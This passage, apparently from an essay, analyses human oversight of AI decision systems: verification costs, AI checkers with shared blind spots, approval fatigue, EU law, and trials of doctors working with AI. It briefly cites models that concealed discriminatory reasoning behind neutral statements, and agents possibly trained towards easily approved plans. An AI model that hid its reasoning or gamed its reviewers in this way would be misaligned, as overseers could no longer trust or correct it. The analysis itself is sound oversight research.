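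These alternatives still take work. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to examine three ways of overseeing agents: setting their task and permissions beforehand, monitoring them as they work, and reconstructing afterwards what they did. It judges all three necessary but limited. It concludes that effective oversight requires someone who knows what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, can control it, and can step in before it is too late. Stepping in soon enough is especially difficult when an agent acts quickly across many systems.

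Narayanan and Kapoor have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The distinction affects how much human oversight an agent needs. Two agents might each get 90% of tasks right. If one always fails on claims from seasonal workers, an agency can send those claims to a person, but somebody has to check all of the other agent's work if it fails unpredictably.

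*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. That is a fair objection to the forecast, but it does less to weaken the advice to go slowly, since trials shouldn't be skipped for a technology that might suddenly become much more powerful. The more serious problem with going slowly is that it delays the benefits of AI.

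Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason companies go slowly, with regulation filling the gaps, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They note that the self-driving companies Cruise and Uber took more risks than Waymo and fell behind it. Catalini and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion and explain it with a model.

### What it costs to check

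The model compares two costs for every task. The first is the cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × recorded knowledge)

The second is the cost to verify, meaning the cost of having a person find out whether the result is right:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

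A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't run, while an investor may wait ten years to learn that a start-up was a bad bet. The wait adds to the cost of checking because the checker remains responsible throughout. Experts can often tell early how something will turn out, which shortens the wait, but they also charge more. If doubling a checker's experience halves the time needed but nearly triples their wage, checking costs about 40% more.

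Automating a task pays when it costs less than a person's wage. Checking is affordable when it costs less than the verification budget, the most a firm will spend on it. These two tests divide all work into four zones.

Suppose a contractor handles unemployment claims for a state. Staff cost $40 per task, and the contractor will spend at most $3 on checking one. (All the figures are invented, and the model simplifies by using the same wage and budget for every task.)

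| Task | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a claim with payroll records | $0.10 | $1 | Safe Industrial: software does it and people can check it |
| Decide whether a mismatch is fraud | $0.50 | $200 | Runaway Risk: software does it and nobody can afford to check it |
| Visit a claimant to collect a missing signature | $300 | $1 | Human Artisan: people do it and others can check it |
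| Meet a local employer and win its trust | $5,000 | $500 | Pure Tacit: people do it and nobody can easily check it |

Tasks can move between zones. As computing gets cheaper, home visits may one day join payroll checks in the Safe Industrial Zone. But if experienced investigators retire and nobody replaces them, checking becomes more expensive and tasks move towards the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues expect both changes at once, because automating junior work also removes the training that produces experts.

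They describe an economy's position with two numbers. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 are in the Safe Industrial Zone, 25 in Runaway Risk, 20 in Human Artisan and 15 in Pure Tacit. The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that software can do cheaply and people can afford to check, here 40%. The *measurability gap* is the number of tasks software can do cheaply (40 + 25 = 65) minus the number people can afford to check (40 + 20 = 60), which is 5.

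Software does 25 tasks that nobody checks, but that gap looks small because most of them are offset by the 20 artisan tasks, which are easy to check but not done by software. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the unchecked tasks as the source of danger. As software takes over the artisan tasks, the gap becomes a better guide to how many tasks go unchecked.

The harm from unchecked work can grow much faster than the work itself. In the model it equals

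(1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share of agents' work) × amount of agents' work,

where alignment is the degree to which agents do what people intended. If agents do 1,000 tasks, people verify 600 of them and alignment is 0.9, the harm is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 units. If agents then do 10,000 tasks and people can still verify only 600, it is 0.1 × 0.94 × 10,000, or 940. The work has grown tenfold and the harm more than twentyfold.

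A sensible firm might still leave verdicts unchecked, because much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose the state pays a contractor $250 for each fraud verdict, one verdict in ten is wrong, and a wrong verdict costs the claimant $3,000. A full check would catch every error. Each unchecked verdict does $300 of harm on average, but the contractor pays only 1% of that, or $3, because few claimants sue.

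- Profit per verdict without checking: $250 − $0.50 − $3 = $246.50.
- Profit per verdict with checking: $250 − $0.50 − $200 = $49.50.
- Harm to claimants per unchecked verdict, after compensation: $297.

The contractor won't check. Its verification budget is $3 because that is all a check saves it. If the law made the contractor pay for all the harm, an unchecked verdict would lose $50.50 and a checked one would still earn $49.50. The verification budget would rise to $300, and fraud decisions would move into the Safe Industrial Zone even if the technology didn't improve. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance for this reason.

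Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with this argument less than it first appears, since they also describe industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which firms neglected safety until regulators made them bear the cost. Markets are much more likely to punish failures that become public. When a self-driving car hits someone, the public soon hears about it and the company may lose its licence, whereas a false accusation of fraud may affect only one person, who can't afford a lawyer.

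A weakness of the model is that Catalini and colleagues define the human part of checking as whatever nobody can yet measure, so a check no longer counts as human verification once a machine can do it. This makes it true almost by definition that people limit what society can safely use. How tight that limit is depends on how much checking machines can take over.

### Can AI check AI?

If AI can do the checking, the cost of verification falls with the price of computing, as the cost of automation does, and the bottleneck could disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor list AI judges among the promising methods of control. Catalini and colleagues call the idea an illusion, because an AI trained on similar data to the one it checks is likely to share its blind spots and accept its plausible mistakes.

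Suppose software makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and an AI checker normally catches 90% of errors. If the checker's failures are unrelated to the software's, 10 errors remain. But if the two share a blind spot that covers half of the errors, the checker misses all 50 of those and 5 of the other 50, which leaves 55. A firm that believed only 10 remained might feel safe tripling its volume. It would then let through 165 errors, more than the 100 it made before it had a checker.

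Still, a checker that removes 45 errors out of 100 is useful, and it should be compared with the human review that a firm can afford. A careful person who also catches 90% of errors, but has time for only 50 of the 1,000 decisions, would find four or five, about a tenth of what the flawed AI checker removes. The person could do more good by reviewing 50 decisions that the AI had already passed. They would probably find two or three errors where the firm expected one at most, which would be a reason not to triple the volume.

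Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty for shared blind spots is large, but it probably varies a great deal. They accept that in some fields checking is far easier than doing the work. For example, people can use a mathematical proof that an AI found without understanding how it found it. There is no reason to expect software that checks proofs by fixed rules to share a language model's blind spots, but no such rules exist for deciding whether a claimant meant to deceive.

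### People make mistakes too

All these arguments assume that human judgement is good enough to be useful. Michigan's experience is a reason for caution, because 44% of the fraud findings that a person had reviewed were still wrong.

Experts in other fields can also do badly. Margondai and colleagues describe a test on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which 21 physicians diagnosed 20% correctly on average and an AI system got between 80% and 85.5%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them search the internet or consult colleagues, which they would normally do. That probably explains some of the gap, but the gap is very large. In another test, people with PhDs answered 65% of hard science questions correctly, or 74% leaving out mistakes they later recognised. So about a quarter of their errors were slips on questions they could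 have got right.

Replacing people with AI doesn't necessarily remove their biases. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2026 study of language models that learned to avoid openly biased statements while their reasoning stayed discriminatory. One official's prejudices may differ from a colleague's, so an appeal to someone else has some chance of success, but if every office uses the same model, the appeal may be decided with the same prejudice. However, a claimant whose result depends on which official handles the case has good reason to prefer the model.

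People can correct a machine's errors even if they are less accurate than it is, as long as they are right in some of the cases where it is wrong and know which cases those are. A physician who gets 20% of hard cases right would do great harm by always overruling a system that gets 80% right. But if a patient has told only that physician that they stopped taking their tablets last week, the physician may be right to overrule the system in that case.

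## The case for people at a few chosen points

Some writers would have an organisation work out where a person's time changes outcomes, put people there and let software do the rest, instead of automating everything or having people approve every step. A physician whose patient has stopped taking their tablets is at such a point, unlike a caseworker who signs 1,000 files a day.

### Review that changes nothing

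People who favor this approach first argue that human approval often works poorly. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies, including laws, official guidance and documents about two controversial kinds of risk-scoring tool. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen emphasize that officials may overrule the software, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

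Green thinks most of these policies require something people can't reliably do. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. Green mentions one case that is more encouraging, in which staff at a child-welfare office overrode many of their software's errors. But Green also worries that human sign-off makes a bad tool look acceptable and gives the agency and the vendor someone junior to blame when it fails.

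Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, that language models make real checking even harder. Older police software produces something narrow, such as a risk score, and an officer weighs it against what else they know. A language model does the officer's own analysis. If it summarises a 60-page case file, the officer has to read the whole file to find out whether the summary omits something important, and that reading is the work the software was supposed to save. An officer who doesn't read the file can judge only whether the summary sounds plausible, and language models write plausible prose even when they are wrong. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can't save this time and still do a real check.

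That is true of approving every summary, but a force could read one file in twenty in full and lose only about 5% of the time it saved. It would learn how often the software goes wrong, though it wouldn't correct errors in the other nineteen. Relins and Birks also argue that there is no agreed definition of a correct summary, which would make the sample's results hard to interpret.

Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve because AI agents keep asking for permission. They warn that this could also make the agents worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for writing plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a possible feedback loop and haven't measured it.

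Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the green labels that companies put on polluting products. Their test is to ask what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, the person is probably there for show. The test needs care, because a reviewer who changes one decision in 1,000 may be inattentive or checking software that is rarely wrong.

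### When a review pays

Whether a review is worth keeping depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it costs. It pays if

error rate × share of errors caught × harm per error > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrongful overrides.

A wrongful override is a case in which the software was right and the reviewer changed its decision.

Suppose a benefit office's software wrongly accuses 2% of the claimants it assesses, a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, and each error does 5,000 of harm. (All figures here are invented.) The review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 5,000, or 60 a case. It costs 40 a case, made up of 25 for the reviewer's time, 5 for the delay, and 10 for cheats the reviewer wrongly clears. The office should keep the review. If better software cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the review saves only 15 a case and the office should drop it. The review breaks even at an error rate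 of about 1.3%.

The share of errors a reviewer catches matters just as much. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a rushed reviewer who catches 5% of its errors saves 5 a case. That might justify a few seconds' glance, but 19 out of 20 errors remain, and claimants who hear that a person approved every decision will probably assume a more careful review.

### Rare disasters and repeated mistakes

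The rule uses averages, which can hide a rare catastrophe. Suppose the improved software, with its 0.5% error rate, also makes one mistake in a million cases that does 100 million of harm, perhaps by stopping payments to a whole city. That adds 100 to the average harm per case. If the reviewer would catch 60% of these disasters, the review saves 75 a case instead of 15 and is worthwhile again. If the reviewer would catch only 10%, because they had never seen one before, the review saves 25 a case, which isn't enough to justify it.

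The office can't easily find out which is true. If it decides 250,000 cases a year, it should expect one such disaster every four years, and it has nearly an even chance of seeing none in three years. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety. It may be easier to limit what the software can do, for example by requiring a person's approval before it stops more than 50 people's payments in a day. Mitchell and colleagues call such limits "bounded autonomy".

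Repeated mistakes cause a different problem, because the rule counts each case separately. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that a clerk who misreads a supplier's web page places one bad order, while an AI purchasing agent that misreads it repeats the mistake until someone notices. The agent places forty orders in their example, and catching the first would have prevented the rest.

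They put this into a formula. If *a* is the share of actions an agent takes without review, *r* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action and *β* a measure of how strongly errors spread, then

average cost per action = *r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

If errors don't spread (*β* = 0), the answer is all or nothing: review everything if *h* is greater than *r*, and otherwise review nothing. If errors do spread and *h* is less than *r*, the cheapest arrangement may be a mixture, with

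*a* = (*r* − *h*) ÷ 2*βh*.

For example, if a review costs 40 units, an unreviewed action causes 12 units of harm and *β* is 1.5, the agent should take 78% of its actions alone. If the harm rises to 32 units, it should take only 8% alone.

The formula supports the third position less strongly than it seems to. In the first example, the best mixture costs about 29 per action, compared with 30 for full automation and 40 for reviewing everything, so an organisation that automated everything would lose little. Darapaneni and colleagues also say that nobody has estimated these quantities for a real system. But the formula treats all actions as alike, whereas most of the benefit of a mixture comes from picking the right ones to review.

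### Choosing what a person sees

One way to choose which cases go to a person is *escalation*, in which the software decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes on the rest. Suppose, as before, that the benefit office has 1,000 cases and the software makes 20 errors. Its confidence is low in 100 of the cases, which contain 11 of the errors, and the other 900 contain the remaining 9.

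| Policy | Errors prevented | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 cases | 12 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Review the 100 unsure cases | 6.6 | 33,000 | 4,000 | 29,000 |

Escalation gives a better result for the effort, since it needs only a tenth of the reviewing. But about 13 errors get through instead of 8, so roughly five more people face a false accusation, and the office's savings may not matter to them. Escalation also works only if the software is less confident when it is likely to be wrong, because nobody reviews the cases it is sure about, including the nine it got wrong.

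*Sampling audits* deal with that weakness. Suppose a fault makes the software wrongly accuse 1% of claimants. By the simple rule, reviewing every case isn't worthwhile, because each review would save an average of 30 and cost 40. But if a reviewer who catches 60% of errors checks 300 cases at random, there is an 84% chance of finding at least one of these errors. The audit costs 12,000, and once the office has found the fault, it can correct the software and repay everyone affected.

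Those 300 checks prevent more harm if the office does them before full release. If the software decides 1,000 cases a day and the reviewer checks ten of them, the audit takes 30 days, during which the software wrongly accuses about 300 people. If the office instead releases the software on only 300 cases and checks them all, it has the same chance of finding the fault, and the software wrongly accuses about three people. This is the argument for *staged release*, which drug-safety staff already practise. Some faults appear only later, for instance when the benefit rules change, so the office would still need to check samples after full release.

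Mitchell and colleagues list many other designs, including one that measures the share of errors a reviewer catches, which the rule needs. An employer can plant known errors among the cases, and a reviewer who finds 30 of 50 catches about 60%. The planted errors also show whether a reviewer who never objects is inattentive or has nothing to object to. Other designs have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, group related actions so that a person can judge them together, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from reviewing it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job.

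The amount of checking should also match an agent's power. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* draws on 18 interviews with practitioners to hypothesize that a mismatch causes either serious risk or needless friction, but it leaves testing to later work.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on human oversight, Article 14, for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge of oversight must be able to

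- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop could often satisfy it. But for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Green's account of the London police is a reason to be uneasy about that exception.

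The list covers what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum for how many errors they catch. Reviewers could have all five abilities and still miss 95% of errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls defining "effective" oversight an unsolved challenge.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must still have competent overseers. The new dates are fixed, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but the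 Act will cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might therefore avoid Article 14 for years.

An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Green argues that, read literally, this rule (Article 22) doesn't cover a decision with any human involvement, which rewards employers for having someone approve the software's decisions without reviewing them. Regulators have tried to close this gap. European guidance requires more than token involvement, and the UK's regulator takes a similar view. Under that guidance,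 the caseworker who signs 1,000 files a day shouldn't count as human involvement, but a claimant would first have to find out how the caseworker works.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in a separate bill. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warns that the change could let a company justify automated decisions simply because its business model depends on them. She works for EDRi, a digital-rights group that opposes much of the bill. The first draft from the Council, which represents member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and the German article *Datenschutz-Reform*. The Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Talks will begin only once the European Parliament has agreed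 its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the Council and Parliament reach a deal.

A claimant's right to a review under Article 22 doesn't depend on whether the review saves more than it costs, so it still applies when a review costs 40 and saves 15. Darapaneni and colleagues treat the law as a constraint, so people review certain decisions whatever the cost and the organisation optimises the rest. They expect organisations to lobby against the constraint when it is expensive.

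### Who chooses the points, and for how long?

People who want more human involvement object that those who choose the points for human review usually profit from speed. This is a serious problem for the rule, because a firm like the fraud contractor, which pays for only 1% of the harm it does, could apply the rule honestly and still review nobody.

Green would require agencies to publish a justification for any tool before they use it, including evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then wait for public review and approval. This also puts people at a chosen point, the decision to adopt the software. The process could delay a good tool by months, but one careful decision covers every later case and may do more good than having people hurriedly sign off on thousands of cases individually.

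Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can identify the important points in advance. A supervisor may rely on a seemingly routine incident summary to decide whether a child is in danger. Software that sorts incoming reports might put one type of crime at the bottom of every queue. They would treat all policing as high-stakes, prefer narrow tools where possible, and pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is evidence about how it behaves in specific police tasks. A pause also has drawbacks, since by their own account the police face rising demand with shrinking budgets. Trials in which officers still do the work by hand and compare their results with the software's could supply some of the missing evidence without exposing anyone to the software's errors.

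Supporters of full automation can object that people will no longer be needed at the chosen points as models improve. In the benefit office, the review is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 1.3%, and better software could reach that rate quickly. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that alignment will remove the need for oversight, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. That may be right, but a system that still fails some people may make too few errors to justify a review.

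A better reply is that organisations give better software bigger jobs. If the error rate falls to 0.5% but each error does 20,000 of harm instead of 5,000, the review saves 60 a case again. However, bigger jobs take longer to check, so the review may cost more than 40.

An office should keep checking a sample of cases after it stops approving each one, because without any checks it wouldn't know whether the error rate was still 0.5%. A few hundred checks after each change to the software might be enough to detect a serious rise in errors. But with 300 checks in a year of 250,000 cases, people would see only about one case in 800.

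## Does a person checking an AI improve its decisions?

In the benefit office example, which used invented figures, the reviewer caught 60% of the software's errors and wrongly cleared only a few cheats. Real reviewers may catch fewer errors and may also replace right answers with wrong ones. More than 150 experiments have compared a person deciding alone, an AI deciding alone, and a person deciding with the AI's help.

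### Two large reviews of the evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, a fairly large effect), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the result is directly relevant to human sign-off.

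The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54).

One research team found both patterns using the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its every answer. When the task was to identify birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who can't recognise fake reviews are unlikely to notice when the AI misjudges one.

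Comparing a human-AI pair with the better of the two working alone sets a demanding standard, because researchers learn which was better only after the experiment. A manager has to choose beforehand and may choose wrongly. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro said that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and suggested testing people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where a pair would be useful.

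About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. When people had to create something, such as text or an image, the pairs slightly outperformed the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.19), though with only 34 results this could be chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which hints that newer systems might work better with people.

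*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does not support that hint. It covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20 but is still clearly negative.

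AI agents found the papers for this review, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The researchers call these checks small and warn that the agents may have missed or misread studies. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so most of the AI systems in the review are weaker than today's.

### Doctors with AI, and AI without doctors

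Some of the clearest recent tests come from medicine, where researchers give doctors written cases and let some of them consult a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through up to six cases each. Those with the model scored 76% and those with only the usual reference works scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial on treatment decisions, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores, but they took longer and didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

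One possible explanation was that the doctors had little practice in questioning a chatbot. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) therefore set up GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's and comment on where they disagreed. In a trial with 70 doctors, the doctors averaged 75% with the usual resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly better than the doctors working with it. The better design closed most of the gap, but the trial still gave no evidence that the doctors improved on the AI.

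The gap was much wider in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). In this trial, 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult kidney cases. An answer counted as right if its top three diagnoses included the correct one. Doctors alone were right in 37% of cases, doctors with GPT-5 in 58%, and GPT-5 alone in 77%.

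Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answers with sources and let them revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
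|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, general diagnosis | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, general diagnosis | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin disease | 71% | 83% | 88% |

Everett and colleagues reused the cases and scoring of the 2024 trial, but the kidney and skin trials each had their own, so scores can't be compared across all four rows. The order is still the same in every row. The models in these trials were well behind the best models of late 2026.

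Written cases favour the AI because somebody has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and typed them up. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctors pasted the whole case into the AI. A family doctor might know that a patient had stopped taking their tablets, but these doctors couldn't. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat clinicians in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. They conclude that their own trial can't show whether an AI should replace doctors in practice.

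The pooled medical evidence is also thin. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Access to a language model raised doctors' combined scores for diagnosis and treatment by about five points, but this estimate came from two studies, and the predicted range for a new study was from 32 points worse to 41 points better.

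### Trusting the AI too much and too little

To score higher than the AI, a person has to overrule it and be right to do so more often than wrong. The counts from Chanda and colleagues show how the physicians fell short:

- The AI was right in 644 decisions.
- Physicians stuck to a correct answer when the AI was wrong 31 times, which added 31.
- They stuck to a wrong answer when the AI was right 61 times, which lost 61.
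- They dropped a correct answer that the AI shared 6 times, which lost 6.
- That left 608 correct decisions, or 82.6%.

The physicians' first answers were right in 48 of the cases that the AI got wrong, so someone who always knew whether to trust the physician or the AI would have got 692 decisions right, or 94%. The physicians gave up 17 of those 48 correct answers, which is consistent with automation bias, but they lost far more correct answers by ignoring good advice from the AI.

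Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, but it also occurs in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a stark example, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms along with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often, so the drop may not be as large in hospitals. But the experiment does show that wrong suggestions can lead even very experienced radiologists to misread images they would otherwise have read correctly.

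The opposite mistake is distrust of algorithms. In the kidney trial, doctors gave 178 answers that were wrong at first when GPT-5 was right, and they corrected only 85 of them. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a mistaken suggestion. These doctors showed almost no automation bias, but they finished about 20 points below the AI because they rejected so much good advice.

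Training people to trust the AI more would lead them to reject less of its correct advice, but could easily lead them to accept more of its wrong advice. In the skin study, citations had both effects. Physicians who were wrong adopted the AI's correct answer in 77% of cases when they thought a source supported it, and in 34% when they didn't. But when the AI was wrong and a source seemed to support it, physicians who were right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 without such a source. The second comparison is based on few cases, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

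Explanations haven't reliably solved the problem either. They made no significant difference in the 2024 review, although the 2026 review found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained its answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is when an organisation would most like an independent opinion.

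As in the benefit office, checking helps less when the AI makes fewer errors, and can even make results worse. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, a checker catches half of an AI's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers.

- If the AI is right 80% of the time, the checker fixes 100 errors and adds 16, a gain of 84.
- If the AI is right 97% of the time, the checker fixes 15 errors and adds about 19, a loss of 4.

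The checker is just as good in the second case, but has fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil. The checker could still be worth having if the errors they fix, such as missed cancers, do much more harm than the ones they add, such as unnecessary scans.

### When agreement means less than it seems

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that even a careful, unprejudiced person can misplace trust and make an AI's decisions worse by making one mistake about where the AI's information comes from.

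In the first example, a doctor and an AI work very well together. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among a million people, 1,000 are ill, so either one alone flags 700 sick people and 9,990 healthy ones. Based on one flag, a person has only a 6.5% chance of being ill (700 ÷ 10,690), which may be too low to justify treatment. If the doctor and the AI rely on different evidence, both flag 490 of the sick people but only about 100 of the healthy ones. Two flags therefore raise the chance to 83.1%, which can justify treatment.

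But suppose both had looked at the same X-ray for the same signs. The AI would then flag exactly the people the doctor flags, and the chance of illness after two flags would still be 6.5%. A doctor who took the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would put the chance at 83.1%. Amin and colleagues call this *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence.

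They then prove a general result for squared error and similar measures of loss:

gain from the AI's advice = value of its new information − cost of misusing it.

The first term is how much an ideal reasoner would gain from the advice, beyond what the person already knew. The second term is how far the real person falls short of that ideal. If the second term is larger, the person does worse with the advice than they would have done without any AI.

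A numerical example shows how the two terms work against each other. Suppose a doctor has to estimate the right dose of a drug and wants to minimize the expected squared error. The doctor has three sources: a rough starting estimate from past patients, their own examination, and the AI's estimate. The *precision* of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so higher is better. Call the three precisions *t*₀, *t*H and *t*A, and let *T* be their sum.

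If the errors are unrelated, the best estimate weights each source by its precision, and its expected squared error is 1/*T*, where *T* is the sum of the precisions used. Suppose the precisions are *t*₀ = 1 for the initial rough estimate, *t*H = 4 for the doctor and *t*A = 8 for the AI. Starting from that rough estimate, the expected squared error is 1/5 (0.200) for the doctor alone, 1/9 (0.111) for the AI alone and 1/13 (0.077) for the two together.

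In practice they share some evidence. Let the overlap, *L*, be the share of the AI's evidence that the doctor already has. If the doctor's estimate is the average of 20 equally good clues and the AI's is the average of 40, then *L* is 0.25 when they share 10 clues and 0.4 when they share 16. A misleading clue that both have pushes both estimates the same way, which gives their errors a covariance of *L*/*t*H. For 16 shared clues, this is 0.4/4, or 0.1. (To check: each clue has precision 0.2 and variance 5, and 16 × 5 ÷ (20 × 40) is also 0.1.)

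A doctor who overlooks the overlap still weights each source by its precision. If the errors of the three sources are *e*₀, *e*H and *e*A, the error of the combined estimate is

(*t*₀*e*₀ + *t*H*e*H + *t*A*e*A) ÷ *T*.

To get the expected squared error, square this and take the average. Each source contributes its precision squared times its variance, which is just its precision, so the three add up to *T*. The shared evidence adds twice the product of the two precisions and the covariance, 2 × *t*H × *t*A × *L*/*t*H, which simplifies to 2*Lt*A. The other cross terms average to zero. The result is

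expected squared error = (*T* + 2*Lt*A) ÷ *T*².

With an overlap of 0.25 this is (13 + 4)/169, or 0.101, so the doctor improves on the AI. With an overlap of 0.4 it is (13 + 6.4)/169, or 0.115, and the AI would do better alone. At an overlap of about 0.36, the doctor neither helps nor hurts.

| Who decides | Error at *L* = 0.25 | Error at *L* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.200 | 0.200 |
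| AI alone | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Doctor with AI, overlooking the overlap | 0.101 | 0.115 |
| Ideal reasoner with both estimates | 0.099 | 0.108 |

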